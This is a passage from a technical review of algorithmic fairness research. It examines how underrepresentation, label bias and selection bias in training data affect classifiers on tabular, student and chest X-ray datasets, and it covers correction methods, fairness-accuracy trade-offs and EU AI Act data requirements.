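Removing a whole group differs from removing part of it, because the classifier learns nothing about the group and applies the other group's rule to it. In the Adult dataset, removing all the women from the training data lowered their true positive rate from 53% to 41%. One likely reason is a column that records "husband" and "wife" as separate values. A model trained only on men can learn that husbands often have high incomes but has no examples of wives. With 80% of the women removed, about 2,500 remain in the training data, which is probably enough for the model to learn the same pattern for wives.

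The same step helped unmarried people, raising their true positive rate from 29% to 37% with logistic regression and from 35% to 51% with the random forest. Only 7% of unmarried people have the positive label, so a classifier trained on their records requires stronger evidence to label them positive. Without those records, it treats them more like married people.

### How proxies carry false labels into predictions

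None of these classifiers received the group attribute, so they could treat the groups differently only through other features. Ceccon and colleagues measured proxy strength, or how well those features reveal the group, by training a second classifier to predict the group from them. They measured its performance by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation of the groups gives 1.

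Flipping all the positive labels produced gaps between 0.48 and 0.67 in the four tasks with a proxy strength above 0.9, and between 0.09 and 0.28 in the other four. Because the tasks also differ in other ways, Ceccon and colleagues repeated the flipping in Adult and Folktables while deleting features one at a time, starting with the one most correlated with the group. As the proxies became weaker, flipping labels widened the gap less.

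Strong proxies for group membership can confine the effect of false labels to the disadvantaged group. In Adult, where proxy strength is 0.93, the men's true positive rate stayed near 60% even after every positive label among the women had been flipped, while the women's fell to 5%. In COMPAS, where proxy strength is 0.69, the rate fell from 85% to 22% for white defendants and from 68% to 7% for Black defendants. The gap narrowed slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15, although the classifier had become nearly useless for both groups. The support vector classifier gave nobody the favourable outcome, so its gap was zero.

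False labels in one group lower the predicted probabilities for everyone if the classifier cannot recognise the group. Suppose half of the people with the positive label belong to the group at every level of the features. Flipping 80% of the group's positive labels removes 40% of all positive labels, so everyone's apparent probability falls to 60% of its true value. The true probability needed for a positive prediction then rises from 0.5 to 0.83 for both groups. Deleting proxies for group membership can therefore reduce a gap caused by label bias, but some of the reduction comes from rejecting more of the advantaged group. A firm that deletes proxies should check each group's true positive rate as well as the difference between them.

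COMPAS is an exception to Ceccon and colleagues' statement that unfairness grew with flipping in every experiment. Their broader conclusion about harm still holds there, because false labels lowered the true positive rate for Black defendants by 61 points, while total removal raised it by 4.

### Leaving a group out or including it with false labels

If removing a group from the training data does little harm and false labels do a lot, a classifier might treat the group better after training on none of its members than after training on badly labelled ones. Ceccon and colleagues tested this by comparing the gap with the whole group left out to the gap with the whole group included. With 20% of the group's positive labels flipped, leaving the group out produced the smaller gap in six of the eight tasks.

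Where leaving a group out was better than including it with biased labels, the advantage was usually small. It was 0.13 for unmarried people in Adult, 0.11 in Crime, 0.09 in German credit, 0.05 in Fitzpatrick17k, and 0.01 for women in Adult and for non-white people in Folktables. Only the advantage for unmarried people is larger than its standard deviation over the ten repetitions (0.06), and leaving them out had already reduced the gap by 0.07 when their labels were correct. Including the group was still better by 0.03 for women in the chest X-rays and by 0.02 for Black defendants in COMPAS. These results support the claim that omission can be better than biased labels, but not that it usually is.

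Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results to justify neglecting inclusion. They recommend that developers with few well-labelled records from a disadvantaged group keep those records for testing, where they can reveal a gap that biased training and test data would hide.

### The sex ratio in chest X-ray data

*Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known evidence that a group's share of the training data matters. The study used the NIH collection (112,120 images of 30,805 patients) and CheXpert (224,316 images of 65,240 patients). Women made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training patients.

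Larrazabal and colleagues fixed each split at 48,568 NIH images or 27,147 CheXpert images, so adding women meant removing men. They also gave both sexes the same number of images of each disease, which ruled out different positive rates as an explanation. They trained three kinds of neural network to recognise 14 conditions, repeated the main experiment with 20 random splits, and tested men and women separately. They measured AUC, the chance that a network scores a random patient with a disease higher than a random patient without it.

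Networks trained only on images of men did worse on women than networks trained only on images of women, and the reverse held for men. When a quarter of the training images came from one sex, average performance for that sex was still significantly lower than with equal numbers. Networks trained on equal numbers did not do measurably worse on either sex than networks trained on that sex alone, although they had half as many images of that sex.

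#### What later studies found

Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, reran the experiment with a different sampling method. Some patients in the NIH data have as many as 184 images, so a few people can dominate training. Weng and colleagues took one image per patient, used training sets with 0%, 50% or 100% women, and tested every network on equal numbers of men and women. They repeated this over ten splits.

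The sex ratio still affected performance, strongly for some diseases, but it did not account for the gaps. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), networks did better on men in the NIH data even after training only on women, but did better on women in CheXpert. Large gaps appeared only when the test images came from NIH, regardless of which collection the training images came from. Cropping out the lower two fifths of every image did not close the gap, although some earlier researchers had suspected that breast tissue obscures the lungs.

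Chest drains may explain part of this. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a drain, which shows up on an X-ray, so a network can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) counted drains in both collections. In NIH, 49.5% of men with pneumothorax and 42.8% of women with it had a drain, so a network that relied on drains would find the disease in more men. In CheXpert, men and women with the disease had drains about equally often, but among patients without it, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had one. The same network would therefore raise more false alarms for men in CheXpert. This pattern matches the reversal between the two collections, and changing the sex ratio would not remove it.

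Recent models trained without a deliberate skew mostly have small gaps between men and women. *CLARiTy* (2025) reports AUC differences between the sexes of 0.001 to 0.003 on 25,595 NIH test images, compared with 0.05 to 0.06 between age bands. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), a network trained on 178,684 images to recognise an enlarged heart had a true positive rate of 48% for men and 46% for women. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found better results for men in all three collections and linked performance to each group's share of the data, but did not vary those shares.

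Results for skin images are similarly lopsided. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) found large gaps in favour of men when the training patients were all or 95% male. The standard model favoured women when all the training patients were female, but models trained on both sexes tended to favour men whatever the share of women. An extreme shortage of one group can therefore matter, but equal numbers don't necessarily produce equal results.

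#### False labels in the X-ray collections

The X-ray experiments varied the sex ratio in data whose labels were already unreliable. Software had extracted the disease labels from radiologists' reports. If a report says only that nothing has changed since the last image, the software may record "no finding" for a patient who is still ill. Weng and colleagues found that performance improved considerably when they chose an image with a disease label for each patient who had one, instead of a random image. They took this as evidence of many false "no finding" labels, especially in the NIH dataset.

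It is less clear whether such errors affect one sex more. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) compared eight radiologists' readings for 500 CheXpert patients and found that they disagreed with the majority about equally often for male (9.3%) and female (9.6%) patients. It concludes that label noise probably contributes little to differences between groups. But this comparison can't detect errors that software made when reading radiology reports, or mistakes that most radiologists share.

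### Small samples and unequal samples

Removing women from a data set lowers their share of the sample and makes the sample smaller. Zhioua, Binkyte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origins of Sampling Bias*, use "sample size bias" for the bias that arises when a sample has the right proportions but too few people, and "underrepresentation bias" for the bias that arises when the proportions are wrong. If half the population is women, a sample of 50 men and 50 women could have sample size bias, and a sample of 9,000 men and 1,000 women could have underrepresentation bias.

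Zhioua and colleagues tested five types of classifier on three standard data sets with six fairness measures to see whether the gap measured after training on a small or unequal sample matches the gap expected in the population. When the original data contained a large disparity, the measures tended to understate it. This can happen because a classifier needs enough examples to learn how the groups differ. If it has seen few unmarried people, for instance, it may not learn how rarely they have high incomes, so it treats them more like married people. The Adult results are consistent with this, since the gap by marital status shrank when all the unmarried people were missing.

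A small gap between groups in a pilot study is therefore weak evidence that a full-scale system will be fair. Zhioua and colleagues found that small or unequal samples had less effect on measures that combine false positives and false negatives, such as AUC and the overall error rate, than on measures like equal opportunity. Small or unequal training sets also made the correction methods they tried less effective.

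Collecting more records of the smaller group typically increased discrimination in these experiments, because the new records had the same biased pattern as the old ones. Balancing the outcomes across groups worked better. For example, if a firm has promoted few women, adding thousands of records of women with the same low promotion rate would give the classifier stronger evidence of that rate, whereas adding records of women promoted at the men's rate would lead it to learn a higher rate for women.

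### Why the studies seem to disagree

The NIH results of Ceccon and colleagues are consistent with those of Larrazabal and colleagues. When Ceccon and colleagues removed every woman from the training data, the true positive rate fell from 44% to 39% for women and from 46% to 45% for men. Ceccon and colleagues call this effect minor because flipped labels had a much larger one. Larrazabal and colleagues tested only whether the sex ratio made a statistically significant difference, and did not compare its effect with that of label bias.

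How much group share matters depends first on whether the groups need different rules. In Folktables, the true positive rates hardly changed when all the non-white people were missing from the training data, which suggests that mostly the same features predict employment for everyone. By contrast, in the simulation by Akpinar and colleagues, each group had its own rule, and removing nearly all of the disadvantaged group at random clearly made the results for that group worse.

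When the rules do differ, the number of people left matters more than the percentage removed. Removing 80% of the women in Adult leaves thousands, but removing 80% of the younger applicants in German credit leaves about 30 for training. The German credit results could also hide a moderate effect, because their standard deviation between repetitions is 0.13 and the original gap is only 0.07. In Folktables, non-white people are only 11% of the sample, so removing them all barely changes what the classifier learns about everyone else.

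The choice of measure can change whether missing people or wrong labels appear more harmful. AUC within a group depends only on the order in which the classifier ranks its members, while equal opportunity also depends on the cutoff. Flipping positive labels at random preserves that order. With enough data, a classifier trained after 80% of women's positive labels were flipped could therefore have a normal AUC for women while rejecting all of them. Researchers who used only AUC might conclude that label bias is harmless.

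A missing group can also create a gap that AUC does not show. Suppose each person has a single score and the scores follow bell curves, as in the earlier example with 85% accuracy, but managers rate women half a standard deviation lower than equally good men. A classifier trained only on men uses the men's cutoff for everyone. We calculate that it recognises 85% of deserving men and 70% of deserving women, yet AUC is 0.93 for both groups. A few hundred women in the training data would be enough to estimate the shift and close most of the gap, provided the classifier can identify which people are women.

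In the X-ray experiment, by contrast, AUC fell for the sex missing from the training data. AUC doesn't depend on the cutoff, so the networks must have ranked those patients less well. Larrazabal and colleagues attribute the drop to structural differences between men's and women's images. A missing group can matter more with images than with a table of a dozen fixed columns, because networks learn their own features from images.

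### What EU law requires of training data

Lawmakers have to decide which of these problems developers must check for. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act covers data for "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes hiring and promotion software and many medical devices. The text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, as amended to July 2026, requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data's statistical properties must also suit the groups of people the system will be used on.

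The article therefore covers both missing people and false labels. It also requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, to take steps against those biases, and to state their assumptions about what the data measure. A firm that treats past promotions as a measure of merit must state that assumption. The article sets no minimum group share or maximum rate of false labels.

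Providers do not have to comply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, applies the rules from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For systems already on the market by then, providers must comply only if the design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must meet the rules by 2 August 2030.

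The amendment also widens an exception that lets developers process sensitive personal data, such as race, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Union intends the exception to apply before the data rules do, so that providers can prepare. Without data on race, a developer cannot compare true positive rates between racial groups or measure how well other features predict race.

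### Detecting the problem in real data

Ceccon and colleagues propose a "data bias profile" to help developers meet requirements like these. It consists of three numbers that a developer can compute without an unskewed test set:

- **Representation difference** is the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's.
- **Separation difference** is meant to detect label bias. It averages two comparisons of how well a classifier separates positive from negative cases. One compares AUC within the two groups. The other asks whether the classifier ranks advantaged positives above disadvantaged negatives more reliably than it ranks disadvantaged positives above advantaged negatives.
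- **Proxy strength** is the AUC of a classifier that predicts the group from the other features.

In tests with deliberate skews, each number generally rose with its own kind of bias and stayed roughly flat with the others, although the separation difference barely changed when labels were flipped in COMPAS. The profile can also help in choosing a remedy. For Adult by marital status, it shows strong proxies and signs of label bias, and deleting the feature most correlated with marital status greatly reduced the gap. Folktables has weak proxies, and the same step had almost no effect. Its representation difference is 0.78, more than twice Adult's 0.36 for gender, so anyone relying on that number alone would have picked the wrong data set for this remedy.

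The separation difference cannot prove that labels are false. In the earlier bell-curve example with the 65% score, where every label is correct, a classifier given gender as an input would have a separation difference of about 0.34, entirely because men and women are promoted at different rates. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish data bias from real group differences this way, and they give no thresholds for how much bias is too much.

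#### Finding individual false labels

A different approach looks for the records most likely to be wrong. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, estimate how much each training record contributes to the classifier's mistakes. For a training record j and a misclassified test case k, the influence score is

−∇L(k) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(j),

where L is the loss, ∇L shows how the loss changes as each weight in the network changes, and H describes how sharply the total training loss curves around the trained weights. The score approximates how much the loss on case k would rise if record j counted slightly more. Records with high average scores over all the misclassified test cases are candidates for checking.

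Jørgensen and colleagues first tested the method on handwritten fours and nines, after relabelling 20% of the 5,949 nines as fours. At one threshold, it flagged almost 90% of the false labels (roughly 1,070) and 0.4% of the correct ones (roughly 40), so nearly every flagged label would need correcting.

False labels were much harder to find in chest X-rays. Jørgensen and colleagues flipped 20% of the positive labels for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). False labels again tended to have higher scores, but many correct labels also had high scores. For one misclassified image, three of the ten most harmful training images had flipped labels, while chance alone would give fewer than two. The network has 11 million weights, so they computed H only for its last layer, which probably made the scores less reliable.

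The method also needs test cases with trustworthy labels. If a firm's test data contain the same false labels as its training data, a classifier that wrongly rejects a deserving woman may appear to be right, and her case will be left out of the calculation. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, avoid this requirement for programs that trace the outlines of objects in images. They train a model on part of the data, flag places in the rest where it confidently contradicts the label, and compare how often this happens in each group. But a confident model can be wrong, especially if it learned from biased labels, so someone still has to check the flagged places by hand.

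## Who gets left out: three ways of removing students from the data

Ceccon and colleagues removed people only at random. Legast and colleagues used student records to test random removal, removal that depends on students' results, and label bias. They also applied eight correction methods to the skewed data and scored every classifier on the original records.

### The fair-world framework

The design builds on work by Favier and colleagues, who treat fairness as a kind of accuracy. They assume a fair world in which some fairness criterion holds, and a biased process that turns it into the data a developer sees. A good correction method leads to accurate predictions about the fair world, even if those predictions match the biased data poorly.

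Two real cases illustrate how data can misrepresent a group. A widely used US health program predicted patients' medical costs as a stand-in for their needs. Less money had historically gone to Black patients than to others with the same needs, so their labels understated how ill they were. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration chose recipients for fraud checks using data that relied heavily on tips from citizens. If citizens reported foreigners more readily than Dutch people who had committed the same fraud, the data overrepresented fraudulent foreigners, even if every record of fraud was correct.

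Nobody can observe the fair world, so Legast and colleagues assume that certain real records describe it. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Take a data set in which two groups have almost the same positive rate.
2. Skew a copy of it by a known rule and a known amount.
3. Train classifiers on the skewed copy, with and without a correction method.
4. Test them on held-out people from the original data and, for comparison, on a skewed version of the same test set.

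### The students and the classifiers

| Data set | Students | Disadvantaged group | Its share | Overall pass rate | Gap in pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 649 | Boys | 40.9% | 84.6% | 5.7 points |
| Student, balanced | 532 | Boys | 50% | 81.2% | 0 |
| Open University, science course | 7,040 | Men | 81.7% | 48.2% | 2.5 points |
| Open University, social science course | 7,632 | Men | 11.6% | 48.7% | 2.6 points |

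The Student data come from a Portuguese language course, and the positive label is a final grade of at least 10. The other records come from online courses, where withdrawing counts as failing. Male students are treated as the disadvantaged group in all four data sets, and they pass slightly less often in three of them.

The Open University records have 17 features. Nine describe the student and the enrolment, such as region, earlier education, age band and disability. The other eight describe activity during the course, such as logins and assignments. Students who withdraw presumably stop logging in, so the activity columns probably come close to recording the outcome. Legast and colleagues also made harder versions of both data sets with only the nine student and enrolment features.

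They trained a neural network, a single decision tree and a random forest, and mainly report the forest because it was the most accurate and stable. All three could use gender as a feature. Besides accuracy, demographic parity and equalized odds, they used two measures of fairness between individuals. One compares each student's prediction with those of the five most similar students. The other gives each student a benefit b, which is 0 for a student wrongly predicted to fail, 1 for a correct prediction and 2 for a student wrongly predicted to pass, and measures how unequal the benefits are:

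index = (1/2N) × Σ[(b/μ)² − 1],

where N is the number of students and μ is the average benefit. A perfect classifier scores zero.

### The three removal rules

- **Random selection** removes a share of the disadvantaged group without regard to their results.
- **Self-selection** also removes a share of the disadvantaged group, but students with lower scores are more likely to go. Legast and colleagues compare this to job openings in male-dominated fields, where less qualified women are less likely to apply than similarly qualified men.
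- **Malicious selection** removes a share of the disadvantaged students who passed and the same share of the advantaged students who failed.

Suppose each group has 400 students, half of whom passed, and the share removed is one half. The self-selection row assumes that 140 of the 200 students removed had failed.

| Rule | Disadvantaged: passed, failed | Pass rate | Advantaged: passed, failed | Pass rate |
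|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 200, 200 | 50% | 200, 200 | 50% |
| Random selection | 100, 100 | 50% | 200, 200 | 50% |
| Self-selection | 140, 60 | 70% | 200, 200 | 50% |
| Malicious selection | 100, 200 | 33% | 200, 100 | 67% |

Malicious selection produces the same kind of skew as the promotion sample that favours men.

Self-selection skews the data in the opposite direction. Because the weaker members of the disadvantaged group are missing, the group looks stronger than it is, and a classifier that uses group membership will favour it. So when Legast and colleagues report unfairness after self-selection, it is against the advantaged group.

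### What removal did to the classifiers

Random selection had almost no effect in the Open University data, even with only nine features. It lowered accuracy somewhat in the Student data, which are much smaller and have a wider initial gap. Legast and colleagues attribute part of this drop to a lower overall pass rate, but in their figures removing boys raises that rate, from 84.6% to about 87% when all of them are removed.

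Self-selection also had a negligible effect on the Open University classifiers with 17 features, but it made those with nine features less fair. The gap between groups grew more on the social science course, where men are a small minority, while accuracy and individual fairness fell more on the science course, where men are a large majority. Self-selection reduced fairness in both versions of the Student data.

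Malicious selection made the forests rely on gender more than self-selection did. With 17 features, this hardly affected their predictions until removal became extreme, but with nine features, unfairness rose directly. The small Student data sets withstood the skew up to a point, and the balanced version withstood more.

As in the promotion example, weaker features leave more people between the two groups' cutoffs, where gender decides the prediction. If both groups start with a pass rate of 50%, removing half of each of the two cells moves the cutoffs to 0.67 and 0.33, and removing 90% moves them to 0.91 and 0.09. If the only feature is a bell-curve score that is 95% accurate, 4% of students fall between the cutoffs when half of each cell is removed, and 16% when 90% is removed. If the score is 65% accurate, 60% of students fall between them when half is removed, and nearly all when 90%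 is removed.

Label bias sharply reduced accuracy, group fairness and individual fairness. On the social science course, overall accuracy barely changed because men are less than 12% of the students, but the measures that compare groups still worsened. Good features protect against the effects of removing students because the remaining labels are correct, so a classifier that predicts them perfectly is also right about the missing students. Good features don't protect against false labels, because a more accurate classifier reproduces those labels more faithfully.

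The strengths of the two skews are not comparable, though. On a grading scale from 0 to 20, a label bias of 0.5 takes five points from every boy, so he needs a 15 to pass instead of a 10. There is no obvious reason to treat this as equal to removing half of a cell. The evidence that label bias is worse comes mainly from the large data sets with 17 features, where only extreme removal did noticeable harm.

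#### Training without the disadvantaged group

When self-selection made a classifier worse, removing the disadvantaged group altogether sometimes improved it again. On the nine-feature Open University data, forests trained only on women were at least as good overall as forests trained on the complete original data. Removing the group did not work in the Student data, where too few students remained.

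Under malicious selection, training without the disadvantaged group brought the gaps between groups close to zero in every data set. With large samples and 17 features, accuracy fell little except at the highest levels of skew. In other cases it could fall a lot. Many women who had failed were missing from the training data, so a classifier with weak features would learn to pass too many students of both sexes.

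These results extend the proposal by Ceccon and colleagues to keep scarce, well-labelled records for testing. The results depend on men and women following much the same patterns. The experiment makes roughly that assumption, but it did not seem to hold in the chest X-rays.

### How a skewed test set misleads

Even a perfect classifier shows a gap in predicted pass rates when the groups' actual pass rates differ. In the example above, it would pass half of each group on the original data, but 67% of the advantaged group and 33% of the disadvantaged group after malicious selection. To close the gap on that test set, a developer would have to make the classifier predict the wrong result for some students.

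Legast and colleagues found this reversal on the science course. After malicious selection, reweighing, leaving out gender and two methods based on error rates all made the classifiers fairer and more accurate on the original test data. On the skewed test data, the same four methods seemed to lower accuracy without narrowing the gap in predicted positive rates. Two other methods narrowed that gap but had in fact created a bias against women, the advantaged group.

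With label bias, the methods' rankings reversed again. The two best methods on the original data looked poor on the biased test data. Leaving out gender looked good on the biased data but greatly reduced accuracy on the original data. Men are 82% of the students on this course, so when a model can't use gender, the men's false labels lower its predictions for women too.

Other researchers have found similar errors when choosing between models. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) compares five strategies for deciding which new records to collect. Uncertainty sampling looked fairest on the observed labels but was the least fair on the true ones. *Principled Bias Detection and Mitigation across the ML Data Lifecycle* (Scarone, 2026) describes a similar failure in credit scoring, where a lender sees repayments only from people whose loans it approved. When the lender repeatedly retrains its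 model on those records, strategies that worsen the selection bias can score well on standard evaluation measures.

### Why a fair model can show a gap

Favier and colleagues prove that the two kinds of bias distort data differently. They assume that whether a label changes, or a person drops out, depends only on the person's group and true label. Under label bias, the probability of a positive label becomes

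(1 − u) × q(x) + v × (1 − q(x)),

where u is the share of the group's positive labels that turn negative and v is the share of its negative labels that turn positive. Everyone's features stay in the data, so a classifier has the same predicted positive rates on the biased data as in the fair world. If the groups have equal positive rates in the fair world, equalising the predicted rates on the biased data moves them in the right direction.

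Selection bias instead multiplies a group's odds by a constant, as in the formula for the promotion samples, and changes which features are common in the group. If people with the positive label are more likely to remain in the data, strong candidates become more common, so a model that gives everyone their true probability will have a higher average prediction for that group than in the fair world. Favier and colleagues prove that if selection helps one group and hurts the other, the fair model must show a gap between the groups on the selected data, unless the features carry no information about the label.

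Forcing that gap to zero therefore overcorrects. The earlier bell-curve example, with a classifier that can use gender, shows by how much. The "equalised" rows are for the most accurate classifier with equal predicted positive rates in the skewed sample.

| Accuracy from the score alone | Classifier | Accuracy, skewed sample | Accuracy, unskewed test set | Men's rate minus women's, unskewed test set |
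|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | Unconstrained | 69% | 61% | +54 points |
| 65% | Equalised | 64% | 65% | −9 points |
| 85% | Unconstrained | 86% | 84% | +14 points |
| 85% | Equalised | 80% | 83% | −20 points |

With the weak score, the constraint appears to lower accuracy by 5 points but actually raises it by 4, and it turns a very large gap in favour of men into a small one in favour of women. With the strong score, the constraint worsens both accuracy and fairness. The unconstrained classifier was already close to fair, and equalising its rates in the skewed sample leaves a larger gap in the other direction.

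### Eight correction methods

Legast and colleagues tested methods that alter the training data or the finished predictions. The table gives their overall judgement of these methods on the original test data, excluding the most extreme skews. "Restores" means the results came close to those of a classifier trained on the original data. "No help" means the effect was mostly neutral or negative, and "harms" means the method introduced significant unfairness.

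| Method | How it works | Label bias | Malicious selection | Self-selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Weights the four cells before training | Helps | Restores | Restores |
| Massaging | Relabels borderline training cases until positive rates match | Helps | Harms | Harms |
| Leaving out gender | Deletes the group attribute | Helps | Restores | Restores |
| Equalized odds post-processing | Changes some predictions at random to equalise error rates | No help | No help | No help |
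| Calibrated equalized odds | Gives some randomly chosen people their group's average probability | No help | Harms | Harms |
| Reject option, demographic parity | Changes uncertain predictions until predicted positive rates match | Restores | Harms | Harms |
| Reject option, equal opportunity | Same, to match true positive rates | Mixed | Mixed | Harms |
| Reject option, average odds | Same, to match the average of the two error-rate gaps | Mixed | Mixed | No help |

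Reweighing suits this kind of selection bias because the bias multiplies each group's odds by a constant, and reweighing corrects them by multiplying by another constant. Under label bias, reweighing mostly helped, but less than several other methods, and it could reduce accuracy when the bias was strong.

Massaging and the reject option for demographic parity work well against label bias because some of their changes correct labels or predictions that the bias had made wrong. Selection bias leaves the labels correct, so massaging adds false ones. On the science course, the resulting unfairness to women grew steadily as malicious selection increased.

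These relabelling methods can also only change outcomes from negative to positive for the disadvantaged group and from positive to negative for the advantaged group. After self-selection, the classifier already favours the disadvantaged group, so each relabelling either widens the gap or leaves it unchanged. A firm whose female applicants are unusually well qualified could make its classifier less fair by applying a method meant to help women.

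Methods based on equalized odds retained some of the bias because they rely on the skewed labels. Several also failed to produce a classifier when the original model made no positive predictions for one group, which is when a correction would matter most.

Leaving out gender worked well because pass rates were nearly equal across genders and the other features were presumably weak proxies for gender. Legast and colleagues expect this approach to work less well where proxies are stronger.

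The experiment did not include methods that build a fairness constraint into training, because such methods can make a model select the worst members of a minority when better ones are available. It therefore provides no evidence for or against Blum and Stangl's result that an equal opportunity constraint can undo a skew.

The evidence for reweighing is also less consistent than the table suggests. In an earlier test on artificial data, Favier and colleagues found that it fell short against selection bias, the problem it should have solved. They suspected that weights have little effect on random forests, but reweighing worked well with the forests Legast and colleagues used. Tree depth may explain the difference. If a tree keeps splitting until each final branch contains only one label, weights cannot change what that branch predicts. Legast and colleagues limited their trees to six levels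 and kept at least ten students in each final branch.

### Whether accuracy and fairness conflict

On the original test data, Legast and colleagues did not find the trade-off between fairness and accuracy that many researchers assume, and several methods improved both. They also found no trade-off between group and individual fairness, or between demographic parity and equalized odds.

For a fixed set of probabilities, however, the trade-off is a mathematical fact whenever a constraint excludes the most accurate classifier. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimate the lowest possible cost. For demographic parity, the best classifier uses a cutoff of

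1/2 + λ/(2π₁) for one group and 1/2 − λ/(2π₀) for the other,

where π₁ and π₀ are the group shares and λ grows as the constraint becomes stricter. The smaller group's cutoff moves further. With the 65% score in the table above, equalising the rates moves the men's cutoff on the sample probability from 0.50 to 0.67 and the women's to 0.33.

Their method needs only each person's group and probability of a positive label, so it can show whether an existing fair classifier is less accurate than it has to be. But if those probabilities come from skewed records, the accuracy limit it calculates applies to the skewed population. In the example, the method would correctly find that fairness lowers accuracy by 5 points in a sample where men are promoted far more often, but would miss that fairness raises accuracy by 4 points in the original population.

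#### Accuracy on unbiased labels

In *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), Wick, Panda and Tristan argue that biased labels create much of the apparent conflict between fairness and accuracy. Researchers often blame label bias for an unfair model, they argue, and then forget about it when they measure accuracy. They generated artificial data with equal positive rates across groups, made some labels false, and scored each classifier on both the false and the true labels. Fairer classifiers sometimes scored worse on the false labels, but they scored better than an ordinary classifier on the true labels, and their advantage grew with the amount of label bias.

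They then used the COMPAS court records, treating the recorded rearrests as true labels and adding false ones. Rearrest rates in these records differ between groups, so a constraint that equalises predictions across groups imposes an equality that the true labels don't have. With little label bias, the constraint reduced accuracy even on the true labels. It improved accuracy again only when the added bias was large enough.

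Selection bias produced the overshoot that Favier and colleagues later explained. Reweighing and a demographic parity penalty, both computed on the selected training data, made classifiers unfair to the advantaged group. Wick and colleagues avoided this by computing the penalty on unlabelled people from the full population:

loss = prediction errors on the labelled data + η × (average probability for group B − average probability for group A)²,

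where η sets the strength of the penalty. The ratio of predicted positive rates then stayed close to 1 however strong the selection was.

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, prove more generally that there are always ideal distributions on which the best classifier is both fair and accurate, while the same classifier shows a trade-off on the biased data. The proof does not show whether any of these distributions describes the actual population.

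Evidence from real labels is scarce because few data sets contain both biased and unbiased labels. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, used one such data set on school performance and trained classifiers on the biased labels. As fairness rose, accuracy fell when they tested on the biased labels but rose when they tested on the unbiased ones. The methods that seemed to offer a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness on the biased labels performed worse on the unbiased ones.

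#### When the existing model is poor

Accuracy and fairness can also improve together without any false labels, if the current model is far from the best possible one. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) studied property tax assessments using 26 million home sales from 2,844 of the 3,007 US counties. Assessors with little information tend to estimate values near the local average, so owners of cheap homes pay too much tax and owners of expensive homes too little. Adding property features to simulated assessment models usually made them more accurate, and accuracy and fairness gains coincided more than 99% of the time.

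This does not contradict the mathematical limit, which applies only to a model that already makes the best use of its data. Smith and colleagues leave open whether further gains in accuracy would eventually reduce fairness. They also measure fairness by how evenly the tax falls on cheap and expensive homes, which differs from the comparisons between two groups used elsewhere. But their labels are sale prices, which are less open to dispute than past promotions, so the result does not depend on an imagined fair world.

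Wick and colleagues accept that earlier findings of a trade-off are sound under the assumptions behind those findings. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether the labels are right and whether the groups' positive rates would be equal in a fair world, and neither can be determined from accuracy scores.

### Whether the original student data are fair

Legast and colleagues acknowledge that real records may contain bias, but argue that their experiment still measures the difference between a starting dataset and a distorted version of it. This defence works for the effects of removal on a classifier, but is weaker for the claim that fairness and accuracy do not conflict. If the groups pass equally often in the test data, a classifier with a large gap between them must be making mistakes, so there is room to improve both fairness and accuracy. Wick and colleagues concede that such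 a finding can seem circular, but point out that improvement is not guaranteed, because a classifier that guesses at random is also fair.

The gaps in the original data are small enough that they could be due to chance. On the two Open University courses, they are about one and a half times the standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference between groups of these sizes. In the Student data, the gap is nearly twice the standard error. However, similar pass rates do not prove that every student got the right result, because a group that deserved to do better could have been marked down to the same level.

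Legast and colleagues made the balanced Student data by randomly removing girls who had passed. Judging by the figures, they removed 117 of about 333 such girls, leaving 50 failures in each group. Elsewhere they treat this kind of removal as selection bias. If girls really did better in the course, the balanced data understate their results, and a classifier that matches those data perfectly is unfair to them.

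Self-selection may already have affected who is in the science course data. Only 18% of the students are women, and if less confident or less prepared women avoided the course, the women in the records are stronger than a representative group would be. Their slightly higher pass rate fits this explanation, but it could also be due to chance.

#### What the data can rule out

Favier and colleagues partly test such assumptions. They distinguish two ideas of a fair world. In one, the groups have equal positive rates. In the other, people with the same features have the same chance of a positive label whatever their group, so the groups' overall rates may differ. They call the second idea "We're All Equal", a name that both Legast and colleagues and Wick and colleagues use for the first.

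In their example, employers judge 63 men and 37 women with different degrees.

| Degree | Men with the positive label | Women with the positive label |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 |

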